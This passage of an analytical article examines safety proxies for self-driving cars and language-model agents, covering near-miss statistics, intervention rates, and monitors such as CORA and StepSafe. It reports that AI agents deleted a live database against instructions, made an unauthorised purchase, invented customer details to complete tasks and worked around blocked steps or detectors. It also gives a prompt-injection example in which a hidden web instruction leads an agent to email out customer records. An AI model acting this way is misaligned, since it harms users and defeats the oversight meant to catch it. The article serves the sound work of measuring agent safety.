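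The car's own braking record also omits the hard braking it forces on other drivers, such as when it cuts in front of them. The car's sensors can usually measure that braking too, and a developer who counts only the car's own braking will miss many of the conflicts the car causes. A 2026 study has examined whether counts of hard braking predict crashes.

The measures overlap less than one might expect:

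| Situation | Time to collision under 1.5 s | Short post-encroachment time | Hard braking | Envelope violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop behind a queue | Yes, unless the formula includes braking | No | No | No |
| Following 5 m behind at 20 m/s | No | Not applicable | No | Yes |
| Emergency stop for the van, then a wait | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by the van |
| Lorry drifts into the side of the car | Only in two dimensions | Not applicable | Perhaps not | Only if the envelope covers the sides |

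### From near misses to a crash estimate

A count of near misses doesn't say how many crashes to expect. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a flood nobody has yet seen, offers a way to get from one to the other. The usual method has four steps:

1. Divide the driving into blocks, such as hours.
2. Record the shortest time to collision in each block.
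3. Put a minus sign in front of each value, so that 2 s becomes −2 and a more dangerous block has a higher number. A collision is at zero.
4. Fit a generalized extreme value distribution to these numbers and read off the probability of reaching zero.

The distribution gives the probability that a block's value is no higher than x:

G(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

The location μ says where typical blocks lie, the scale σ how widely they spread, and the shape ξ how quickly the extreme end, or tail, dies away. If ξ is negative, the tail stops at a definite limit. If it is positive, extreme values stay fairly likely a long way out. The crash probability for one block is

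p = 1 − G(0) = 1 − exp{ −[1 − ξμ/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

Suppose that μ is −2 s, σ is 0.5 s and ξ is −0.1. The square bracket is then 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Raised to the power of 10, it gives 0.0060, so p is about 0.006. If ξ is −0.2 instead, the bracket is 0.2, the exponent is 5, and p is about 0.0003. With hour-long blocks, this change of 0.1 in ξ cuts the estimated crash rate by a factor of nineteen, from one crash every 166 hours to one every 3,100 hours.

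The data that have to decide between these shapes barely differ:

| Shape ξ | Closest approach in a typical (median) block | Closest approach exceeded in danger by 1 block in 20 | Crash probability per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 s | 0.51 s | 1 in 55 |
| −0.1 | 1.82 s | 0.72 s | 1 in 166 |
| −0.2 | 1.82 s | 0.88 s | 1 in 3,100 |
| −0.25 | 1.82 s | 0.95 s | zero |

(When the shape is zero, the formula takes its limiting form, G(x) = exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/σ]}.) With 100 blocks, only about five lie beyond the level in the third column, and the estimate of whether a crash is fairly likely or impossible depends on those five. This difficulty is well known. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (2025), which treats each traffic-light cycle as a block, also notes that the shape is hard to estimate accurately.

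Dividing the same driving into more, smaller blocks gives more values to fit, but *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval* (2023) explains that the theory holds only when each block contains many observations. The method also discards everything except the closest approach in each block. An alternative keeps every conflict beyond a chosen threshold and fits a related distribution, the generalized Pareto. This uses more of the data, but an arbitrary threshold can bias the result. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025) therefore estimates the threshold together with the model's other parameters, using conflicts from three intersections in Surrey, British Columbia.

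The case for extreme value methods is that, unlike a regression of crash counts on conflict counts, they don't need crash data. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) cites earlier studies in which these methods predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression did. However, a method can rank intersections well and still be badly wrong about how many crashes an automated fleet will have.

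Predicting crashes from near misses also assumes that crashes are extreme cases of the same process that produces near misses, and more data does not remove this assumption. It is reasonable for a driver who brakes a little late every day and one day brakes too late, but less so for software that keeps generous gaps from everything it detects and occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian. The software's near misses may then include few severe cases, while its crashes come from detection failures that do not appear among them.

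### Estimates from automated-vehicle data

Automated vehicles are useful for this work because they record everyone around them several times a second. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) used recordings from Waymo's cars at six sites, two each in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Each recording was 20 seconds long, too short to divide into blocks of time, so the researchers treated each pair of vehicles in conflict as a block, which gave them between 45 and 108 blocks per site.

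The Phoenix results show the shape problem in real data. In the simplest model, the estimated shape was −0.55, with a 95% interval from −0.68 to −0.42. Putting this shape and the published location and scale into the crash formula gives a crash probability of about 1 in 2,000 per conflict. With the same location and scale, a crash is impossible if the shape is −0.68 and happens in about 1 conflict in 28 if it is −0.42. A model that let the distribution vary with the vehicles' speeds and accelerations fitted better, and its estimated shape was about +0.02, so the tail no longer had a limit.

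The Waymo recordings carried no exact dates or places, so nobody could compare the estimates with crashes. The researchers compared them with observed near misses instead. Adding up the six sites gives these totals:

| Time to collision below | Near misses estimated | Near misses observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 s | 83 | 76 |
| 0.7 s | 49 | 38 |
| 0.5 s | 22 | 15 |
| 0.2 s | 4.8 | 2 |

The model performs well at 0.9 s but overestimates more as events get closer to a collision. The last row contains too few events to prove much, but the trend suggests that the model may overestimate even more at zero, where the estimate matters.

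In a later study, *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, the same group (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) examined 28 sites along Biscayne Boulevard in Miami using Argoverse 2, a public dataset that self-driving cars collected in 2021. They modelled each vehicle as a rectangle of its true size and also counted near misses with kerbs and medians, which most earlier work had ignored. They held the shape parameter constant as speed and the other traffic variables changed, because letting it vary tends to make the estimates unstable. Even so, two models fitted to the same data gave shape estimates of −0.31 and −0.68 for conflicts between vehicles at intersections.

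Anis and colleagues tested the better model on the 30% of blocks they had held back. Given one severe near miss and one milder conflict between vehicles away from intersections, the model rated the severe one as riskier 89% of the time. For near misses with kerbs and medians at intersections, the figure was 75%. This test is easier than it sounds because the model's inputs included the distance and relative speed of the two vehicles at their closest approach, and time to collision is largely a combination of those two. The model again predicted too many of the most severe events. Crash records for the road were too imprecise to match with individual near misses. Anis and colleagues say their result measures conflict risk and should not be read as a prediction of crashes.

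The scenes in Argoverse 2 were deliberately chosen to be busy and unusual, so the estimates apply to those scenes and not to typical traffic on the boulevard. Anis and colleagues describe filtering vehicle speeds with a window that spans the whole 11-second clip, which would almost completely smooth out half a second of hard braking.

Both studies analysed all the vehicles that the cars' sensors could see, most of them driven by people. Their results therefore estimate how risky a stretch of road is and give little information about how safely the automated car drove. A developer could apply the same method to its own agent by keeping only the conflicts involving the agent. The developer would then need the number of blocks per mile to convert a probability per block into a crash rate, as well as a human benchmark measured the same way. Such benchmarks take a lot of driving. A US government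 study of lorry drivers, *Naturalistic Driving Data Baseline for Automated Driving System-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2021), drew its crash and near-crash baseline from 3.44 billion miles and more than 3,700 crashes.

For an agent that changes every week, the main obstacle is the small number of blocks. If each version yields 100 conflicts, the uncertainty in the shape will hide any realistic difference in crash probability. The developer could pool versions and assume that they share a shape, which makes the estimates steadier. But an update that adds a new kind of rare failure changes the part of the distribution that pooling assumes is constant. Until there is much more data, comparing how often each version comes within one second of a collision is more trustworthy than comparing their extrapolated crash rates.

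### Broken rules

Unlike near misses, many rule violations can be identified without predicting where vehicles would have gone. Whether a car stopped at a stop sign, for example, doesn't depend on a simulation of the other driver. The rule was in force before the event and applies to everybody, so a company can't redefine it as easily as Apple redefined a disengagement. Violations are also far more common than crashes.

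Rule violations have limited validity as a measure of safety. Some are harmless or even sensible. A car may cross a solid line to get round a double-parked lorry when nothing is coming, and a car that refuses to do so may block the street behind it. Plenty of dangerous driving also breaks no specific rule. For example, an agent may enter a junction on green at the speed limit although another car is visibly about to run the red light. The docking spacecraft could likewise crash without breaking its filter's speed limit.

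Recording the margin of each violation, such as the time to the nearest road user, makes the count more informative. Suppose version A of an agent commits 50 violations in a month, two of them with another road user less than three seconds away. Version B commits 30, six of them that close. The total has fallen by 40%, but the number of violations that could have hurt someone has tripled. With such small numbers, the rise could be due to chance, so the developer should examine each of the six cases before drawing a conclusion.

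When routes change, violations per opportunity, such as failures to stop per 1,000 stop signs approached, are easier to compare than violations per mile.

### Who notices when nobody is driving

A supervisor in the car can record that it ran a red light. Without a supervisor, the first source is the car's own log. Engineers turn each rule into a test that software can run, for instance that the car's speed must fall below 0.1 m/s at some point in the last three metres before a stop line. This test needs an accurate map of the stop lines, and engineers have to choose its limits. A car that slows only to 0.2 m/s before crossing the line fails the test, although most police officers would ignore it.

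Failure to yield is harder to test because the software has to determine who had priority and whether the other road user had to brake or swerve, which involves the same uncertainties as the near-miss measures. In the encounter with the van, for example, the log would need to record which vehicle had the right of way and how much, if at all, the van had to slow down.

A more serious limitation is that the agent's own errors can keep violations out of the log. If a car misidentifies a red light as green, it will record a lawful crossing. A car with an outdated map won't record driving in a closed lane as a violation. This matters for temporary rules, such as those around construction zones, which Waymo's cars have entered by mistake. Developers can reduce this problem by rerunning the recordings through different perception software, or by having people review a random sample of trips with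 no logged violations.

Outside observers don't share the agent's mistakes, but they see only part of its driving. Police officers and passers-by report what they happen to notice, and they notice some violations much more readily than others. Fixed sensors are more systematic. Salah and colleagues favour roadside lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A typical unit covers a radius of up to 100 m and works in the dark, though heavy rain, fog and snow reduce its range. Lidar doesn't record faces or number plates, which helps protect privacy, but an investigator would have to match the recorded paths with the company's trip logs to identify the automated vehicle.

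Comparing two independent sources can also give an estimate of how many violations both missed. Suppose that the car's log and a set of roadside sensors cover the same trips. The log contains 40 violations, the sensors detect 30, and 20 appear in both. The log therefore contains two-thirds of the violations that the sensors detected. If it also contains two-thirds of all violations, the true total is about 60. The two sources together recorded 50, so both missed about ten. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The estimate will be too low if both sources tend to detect the same blatant violations, as they probably do.

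An agent trained to avoid violations may learn to break the rule where the detector fails, as the Road Runner agent did with its Blocker, and the violation count would still fall. The developer therefore needs to measure violations with a separate detector that isn't used in training, which can reveal the problem if it doesn't miss the same violations.

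## Proxies for language-model agents

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it runs some of that text as commands, for example to search a database, edit a file, issue a refund or press a button on a website. The agent reads the result of each command and chooses the next one, until it finishes the task or somebody stops it. A mistaken command can do serious damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it.

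Developers change these agents by releasing new models, and some agents also change between releases. *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that keep a memory from one task to the next and adapt to their users' revisions and rollbacks. Two people using the same model may have agents that behave differently, so the model's name is no longer enough to identify the agent behind a count.

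### What counts as a correction

For a car, a correction usually means that somebody takes the wheel. For a software agent it can take four forms:

- The user refuses approval when the software asks before running a command.
- The user interrupts the agent while it is working.
- The user undoes an action after it has taken effect.
- A checker, usually a set of rules or a second model, blocks a command before it runs.

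Undos should be counted separately because the harm may already have happened. A user can restore a deleted file from a backup but cannot recall an email containing customer records.

Approvals that the user grants are harder to classify. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) counts manual approvals as human interventions, along with corrections and rollbacks. An approval doesn't block, replace or alter anything, so it isn't a control correction in the sense used here. If approvals count, a product that asks before every action has an intervention rate of 100%, which drops to almost zero when the user switches on automatic approval, even though the agent is the same.

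### Steps, tasks and minutes

Miles vary in danger but are the same length for every car, whereas an agent's step, usually one command, has no fixed size. If two agents do the same job with one correction each, but one takes 10 steps and the other takes 40, their correction rates are 10% and 2.5% per step, even though their users had to intervene equally often.

Steps also differ in risk. Xu contrasts read-only queries with actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments. An agent that mostly reads documents can complete thousands of safe steps without showing how it handles payments. As with stop signs, errors per opportunity, such as wrong payments per 1,000 payments, are more informative.

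Larger units vary even more. A turn, for example, runs from a user's message until the agent stops. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions, including those with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest had grown to more than 45 minutes. A rate per turn counts a 45-second turn and a 45-minute turn equally, although the second is 60 times as long.

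The intervention rate also depends on whether blocked commands count in the denominator. If a checker rejects three proposals in a row and accepts the fourth, it has intervened on three of four proposals, or 75%. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, count only executed commands as tool calls, so the same events would give a rate of 300% per tool call.

### The formulas and their directions

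Xu lists three rates for N tasks, where task i has Tᵢ steps:

policy violation rate = Σqᵢ / N

human intervention rate = Σhᵢ / N

interventions per step = ΣHᵢ / ΣTᵢ

Xu doesn't define qᵢ, hᵢ or Hᵢ. The natural reading is that qᵢ is 1 if the task contained a violation and 0 if it didn't, hᵢ is 1 if a human intervened and 0 otherwise, and Hᵢ is the number of interventions. But hᵢ could also be a number of interventions. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks of 10 steps each, and humans intervene 50 times, spread over ten difficult tasks. The human intervention rate is then 10% of tasks if hᵢ is binary, or 0.5 per task if hᵢ is a count. The rate of interventions per step is 5%.

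Rabanser and colleagues use a language model to read the record of each run and look for broken rules. They then compute:

compliance = share of tasks without a violation

harm severity score = 1 − average severity of the tasks with a violation

safety score = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity score)

A task's severity is that of its worst violation, with values of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. All three scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The harm severity score is easy to misread, because 0.9 means that violations were mild. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes this score as the intensity of the consequences, but its formula gives more intense consequences a lower score. The paper also lists a measure called risk, (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity score), for which lower is safer.

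Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10 of 100 tasks. Six violations are low severity, three are medium and one is high, so the average severity is 0.4. An update then eliminates the six low-severity violations and changes nothing else.

| Measure | Before the update | After the update | Safer direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violation rate | 10% | 4% | Down |
| Compliance | 0.90 | 0.96 | Up |
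| Harm severity score | 0.60 | 0.38 | Up |
| Safety score | 0.960 | 0.975 | Up |
| Risk | 0.040 | 0.025 | Down |

The harm severity score gets worse even though the agent has become safer, because it averages only over tasks with violations, and the remaining violations are more serious. The score can be interpreted only alongside compliance.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities could hide rare disasters. Their safety score has some of the same weakness. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%, although the two would be very different for a bank.

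In a test of 15 models on τ-bench, a simulation in which agents handle airline customers' bookings and refunds, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Each model completed only 130 runs (26 tasks, five times each), so by the rule of 3, a model with no observed violations could still have a true violation rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The real uncertainty is larger, because repeated runs of the same task are not independent.

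The benchmark originally had 50 airline tasks, but 24 of them contained errors such as wrong answer keys. Safety scores improved for almost every model when Rabanser and colleagues removed these tasks, so the errors probably caused some of the apparent violations. They also acknowledge that the model judging violations can be unreliable.

### What an intervention rate leaves out

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 steps, of which 20 would cause harm. A checker stops 15 of the harmful steps and 35 harmless ones.

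intervention rate = (15 + 35) / 1,000 = 5%

harm rate = (20 − 15) / 1,000 = 0.5%

share of interventions that were necessary = 15 / 50 = 30%

Someone who knows only the 5% cannot work out the other two figures, because very different combinations of agent and checker produce it:

| Harmful steps proposed | Harmful steps stopped | Harmless steps stopped | Intervention rate | Harm rate | Necessary interventions |
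|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 35 | 5% | 0.5% | 30% |
| 20 | 0 | 50 | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 5% | 0% | 40% |
| 60 | 50 | 0 | 5% | 1% | 100% |

In the last row every intervention was necessary, yet twice as much harm got through as in the first row, because the agent proposed more harmful steps. The software logs interventions, but to find the other two rates, somebody has to judge the steps the checker stopped and look for harm among the 950 it allowed.

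### A checker with a harm budget

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. A model called the Guardian gives each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, another model decides whether to abort, ask the user or make the agent reconsider.

The threshold comes from a statistical method called conformal risk control. The developer chooses a tolerable harm rate α, collects n steps that people or software have labelled as harmful or harmless, and picks the highest threshold for which

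(harmful steps let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

One of the experiments used 1,075 labelled steps and an α of 5%, so the threshold could let through at most 52 harmful steps. If new steps are like the labelled ones, the expected harm rate stays at or below 5%.

The guarantee is weaker than Feng and colleagues suggest. The formula limits harmful autonomous actions as a share of all proposed steps, including blocked ones, but they present α as a limit on the share of autonomous actions that are harmful. If the checker blocks half the steps, a harm rate of 1% of proposed steps is 2% of the actions that run. The guarantee also depends on new steps resembling the labelled ones. An update that changes what the agent proposes can break it, so the developer would need to label new steps and set the threshold again.

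Feng and colleagues tested CORA on 150 tasks designed to lead to harm. They compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5 and with the phone agent AutoGLM, both with and without a simpler safeguard of hand-written rules for AutoGLM. Goal achievement measures whether the system handled a task correctly, which for some tasks means refusing it.

| System | Harm rate | Over-intervention rate | Goal achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
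| AutoGLM alone | 3.58% | 1.58% | 44% |
| AutoGLM with hand-written rules | 24.37% | 46.15% | 47% |
| CORA | 4.37% | 19.23% | 80% |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.40% | 0.80% | 38% |

The hand-written rules had the highest rates of both over-intervention and harm. CORA was much better at deciding when to intervene, but its harm rate was no lower than that of AutoGLM without a checker. GPT-5 caused the least harm, which Feng and colleagues attribute to extreme caution or giving up early. A harm rate, like a correction count, needs to be reported with a measure of what the agent accomplished.

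On 150 ordinary tasks, CORA's over-intervention rate was 0.42%. These tasks contain no harmful steps by design, so adding them to the harmful tasks halved every system's harm rate, and CORA's combined rate of 2.19% does not show an improvement. Its combined over-intervention rate of 9.83% also depends on the even mix of harmful and ordinary tasks. If harmful tasks supplied 1% of the steps, it would be about 0.6%. Published rates for checkers therefore mean little unless the mix of tasks is reported with them.

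### After the block

When a checker blocks a step, the agent still has to find an acceptable way to finish the job. In 2,970 runs, Sah and colleagues tested whether agents can do this, using two small open models as customer-service agents for a simulated airline and shop. Some agents acted directly. Others had a verifier, which was the same model with different instructions. When the verifier rejected an action, it could explain why, and the agent tried again. After three rejections in a row, the software let the last proposal through.

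After nearly 85% of interventions, the agents failed to find a safe alternative. The best combination of model and verifier completed 5.3% of its tasks without breaking a rule, and most combinations did worse. The agents completed more tasks overall, but they usually broke a rule along the way, often by making up a customer's details. In one run without a verifier, the customer was reluctant to share personal information, so the agent looked up a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the run counted as a success.

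Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of forbidden proposals from the larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, in the shop. That rate is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The verifier intervened in only half of the 690 shop runs where it checked this model, while an audit of the logs found made-up data in 93.7% of all the model's shop runs. The verifier must have missed much of this data, so the 94.1% presumably covers only the kinds of violation it could detect. An interception rate requires a count of violations that doesn't come from the verifier itself.

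With the verifier, each run also processed two to nearly three times as much text. Sah and colleagues note that much larger models may recover better. Today's leading agents are far more capable than the two tested here. But a developer can measure recovery for any agent by reporting how many runs with an intervention ended in success without a violation.

### Intervening before it is too late

An intervention can be justified and still come too late. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three points in every recorded run that ends in harm: the first step at which a monitor could detect the risk, the step that breaks a rule, and the last step at which stopping the agent would still prevent the harm.

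Suppose an agent is preparing a sales report. At step 3 it opens a web page with a hidden instruction to send customer records to an outside address. At step 5 it copies the records into an email, which company policy forbids, and at step 6 it sends the email. A monitor should intervene from step 3 to step 6, because any earlier it would interrupt legitimate work and any later the records would already have been sent.

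Gu and colleagues trained a monitor, StepSafe, to let the agent continue until a risk is visible, ask the user while a question can still help, and stop the agent when harm is close. They tested its timing on 1,260 unsafe runs. The larger version first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.3% of the runs, intervened earlier in about 60%, and missed 10.9%.

In the StepSafe experiment, an intervention is timely if it comes at the last preventable step or one step before, and early if it comes sooner. This suits a checker that holds each action until it has made a decision. A person watching the agent work needs more warning, because an email, for example, will have gone before the person can react. The experiment used recorded runs, so it can't show what the agents would have done if StepSafe had stopped them.

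A monitor can avoid missing anything by interrupting almost everything. Across all five of the benchmarks that Gu and colleagues used, the results were:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs with no intervention in time | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| StepSafe, larger version | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| StepSafe, smaller version | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |

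Unsafe runs are common in these benchmarks and presumably much rarer in ordinary use. If 1% of an agent's runs were unsafe, then in 10,000 runs the larger StepSafe would intervene in time in 78 of the 100 unsafe ones, but it would also interrupt about 2,500 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only about 3% of its interventions would be necessary, compared with about 6% if Claude Sonnet 5 were the monitor.

This affects how to interpret intervention counts for an agent that is improving. If training made unsafe runs ten times rarer, the larger StepSafe would still intervene in about 25% of runs, down from about 26%, because nearly all of its interventions are false alarms. The share of its interventions that were necessary would fall to about 0.3%. These metrics would make the monitor look much worse and hide the agent's improvement, even though the monitor had not changed.

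### Harm while the agent is thinking

When an agent controls a machine, harm can occur while the agent is still deciding what to do. In *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), eight models steered a robot through a simulated city with pedestrians, vehicles, slippery surfaces and traffic rules. The simulator recorded each collision, hazard and violation, so no model had to judge what had happened. The robot reached its destination in 94.4% of runs but completed only 0.7% of runs without a safety event.

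To isolate the effect of thinking time, they ran the most crowded setting with the city either frozen or still running while the model chose its next move.

| | City frozen | City running |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Runs that did so without a safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| Collisions per run while the model was deciding | 0 | 34.3 |

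Telling the models to reason for longer slightly reduced collisions during movement, from 6.4 to 5.9 per run, but raised collisions during deliberation from 34.3 to 56.1. A rate per step would hide the effect of longer response times, because a 50-second step counts the same as a five-second one. Xu and colleagues found a better measure of exposure by multiplying a model's average response time by its average number of decisions per run. The product accounted for 93% of the differences in collisions between the models, though with only eight models the fit may be partly chance.

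The collision counts are not credible forecasts, because 34 contacts per run with a robot waiting for its next instruction suggest that the simulated pedestrians make little effort to walk around it. Xu and colleagues also gave slightly different instructions when the city kept running, encouraging shorter moves. The comparison still shows that pausing the simulated world during a test can hide most of the harm.

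### How experience changes supervision

A checker applies the same threshold on its thousandth day as on its first. People change how they supervise as they get used to a tool, and Anthropic's study shows this for Claude Code. By default the software asks the user to approve each action, as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, points out. Users can switch to automatic approval. Blockchain News gives these figures:

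| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | more than 40%, after 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | about 5% | about 9% |

Experienced users let the agent act without approval more often, and they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's explanation, which CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* reproduces, is that these users stop reviewing every action and intervene only when needed. A user who approves each command can stop a bad one by refusing it, but a user who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt the agent.

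Suppose the agent makes the same mistakes for new and experienced users. As users gained experience, they would refuse fewer commands and interrupt the agent more often, so it would appear to improve if a developer tracked only refusals and to get worse if they tracked only interruptions. Adding the two counts is better but still imperfect, because a person who reads every command may catch different errors from one who glances at the screen occasionally.

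Experienced users also interrupt more during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, and may set more ambitious tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who gave up after ten. The Decoder reasonably plays down the increase in interruptions, since even experienced users don't interrupt more than 90% of turns.

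gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that inside Anthropic, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell 39% between August and December, from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The agent may have improved, or people may have become less ready to intervene, as the supervisors of test cars did. The higher success rate favours the first explanation, but it doesn't show how safe the agent was, because an agent can complete a task and still do something harmful that nobody notices.

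### Actions that nobody corrected

A count of users' refusals leaves out harmful actions that the user had no chance to refuse. For example, Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, made an unauthorised purchase without asking the user to confirm it.

Such an action can also go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a company tests an agent with live internet access, and in July the agent sends a false tip to a police website. The site marks the tip as spam, and nobody at the company finds out until September.

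For those two months, the false tip is missing from every count described here, because nobody refused, interrupted or undid it and no checker blocked it. A violation rate for July calculated in August also omits it, which is a reason to publish such rates with the date of the last search and revise them when new cases turn up. The record can be even more misleading when an agent works around a restriction. If the software blocks one attempt and the agent succeeds by another route, the log may show one successful intervention and no harm.

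As with missed takeovers, a developer can look for uncorrected actions in a random sample, which works if the problem is fairly common. In the example of 1,000 steps, a reviewer who read 200 of the 950 steps that ran would expect to find about one of the five harmful ones. For something as rare as a false police tip, listing and reviewing every action that affected somebody outside the company, such as a submitted form, a sent message or a payment, would be more efficient. The company could prevent such actions by cutting off internet access during tests, but a count of zero afterwards would give no evidence that the agent had improved.

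## Testing a proxy against actual harm

Before relying on any of these proxies, someone has to check whether a lower count means less harm. People make three different claims for a proxy, and the evidence they need gets stronger from one to the next:

- **Association:** the proxy is higher where harm is higher. Roads with more hard braking have more crashes, for example.
- **Prediction:** the proxy forecasts later harm for a given system. If one version of a car's software has more near misses in March, it goes on to have more crashes in the spring.
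- **Cause:** a change to the system that lowers the proxy also lowers harm.

A road engineer looking for dangerous junctions needs only a proxy that is associated with harm. A regulator who uses a company's record to decide whether its cars may drive without supervisors needs a proxy that predicts harm. A developer who keeps the updates that reduce takeovers, or who trains an agent to avoid corrections, relies on the claim that reducing the proxy reduces harm. That claim can be false even when the proxy is associated with harm and predicts it.

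### A drug that improved the proxy

A medical trial that waits for deaths can take years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reviews what researchers found when they later counted the deaths.

Their best-known case concerns ventricular arrhythmias, irregular heartbeats associated with almost four times the risk of death from heart complications. More than 200,000 Americans a year were taking three new drugs that suppressed these arrhythmias before anyone had tested whether the drugs saved lives. Researchers in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then gave two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, or a placebo to 1,498 people who had survived a heart attack. They chose patients whose arrhythmia the drugs could suppress, so the surrogate, arrhythmia, was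 improving as intended. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment still makes the outcome worse.

The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a criterion that excludes such cases in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Once the history of the surrogate is known, the rate of the true outcome must not depend on the treatment. *Informed decision‐making* gives the criterion in symbols, which in simplified form are:

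λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t)

Here λ is the rate at which the outcome occurs at time t, S is the surrogate's history up to t, and Z is the treatment. The first line requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. The second requires only that the surrogate be associated with the outcome.

For a self-driving car, Z is the software version, S is the record of takeovers, and the outcome is whether the car crashes. If two cars have the same record of takeovers, knowing which version each one runs must not help predict which will crash. To see how an update can fail this test, suppose every week has the same mileage.

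| | Crashes per million miles, weeks with few takeovers | Crashes per million miles, weeks with many takeovers | Share of weeks with many takeovers | Crashes per million miles overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1 | 3 | 50% | 2.0 |
| New version | 2 | 6 | 10% | 2.4 |

With either version, a week with many takeovers is three times as dangerous as a week with few, so an analyst who studied one version at a time would find takeovers an excellent proxy for danger. The update makes weeks with many takeovers much rarer, but crashes rise by 20% because the new version is twice as dangerous at any given level of takeovers.

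Few surrogates could pass Prentice's test in full. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard very high and probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* considers the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. A more practical approach is to collect many trials and check whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* calls this trial-level surrogacy. For a learning agent, each update would count as one trial.

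### How an update could break the link

Fleming and DeMets describe four ways in which a surrogate can fail, and each has a plausible counterpart in driving:

- The surrogate may not be on the path that leads to harm. Passengers' complaints about jerky driving might go with crashes, but a softer suspension would reduce only the complaints.
- The treatment may act on one path to harm and leave the others alone. An update that handles merging traffic better could remove most takeovers while the car still fails to detect some pedestrians.
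- The treatment may reduce harm by a path that the surrogate does not register. Better detection of pedestrians at night might prevent deaths without changing the takeover rate, and a developer who looked only at takeovers might drop the improvement.
- The treatment may have a separate effect of its own. An update that makes braking gentler could reduce both hard braking and takeovers, and also lengthen the stopping distance in an emergency.

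Fleming and DeMets consider the separate effect the most important of these. It also seems the most worrying for learning agents, because a proxy chosen to measure the intended improvement may not capture the side effects of retraining.

The same surrogate can work for one treatment and fail for another. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total mortality rose by 1%. In a later Scandinavian trial, the drug simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%. Evidence for or against a proxy such as cholesterol or hard braking therefore applies only to the kind of change that was tested.

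### Hard braking on 165,000 stretches of road

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, January 2026), the largest recent test of a driving proxy, examined whether hard braking is associated with police-reported crashes on individual road segments in Virginia and California. Most of the researchers work at Google, whose Android Auto software supplied the braking data from cars that were using navigation. They counted each time deceleration passed a threshold, which the paper doesn't state, and divided the count by the distance driven.

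Their model multiplies exposure by a crash rate that depends on the road:

expected crashes = traffic volume × segment length × years × exp(β₀ + β₁ log H + β₂X₂ + …)

H is the rate of hard braking, and the X terms describe the road type, the number of lanes, ramps, changes in the number of lanes, and bends. Li and colleagues assumed that crash counts follow a negative binomial distribution, which allows for more variation between segments than chance alone would produce. The coefficient β₁ shows how crashes vary with hard braking among otherwise similar segments. The last two rows below convert it into crash rates, assuming natural logarithms.

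| | Virginia | California |
|---|---|---|
| Road segments | 65,518 | 100,102 |
| Crashes in ten years | 428,046 | 1,309,059 |
| β₁ (standard error) | 0.23 (0.02) | 0.02 (0.007) |
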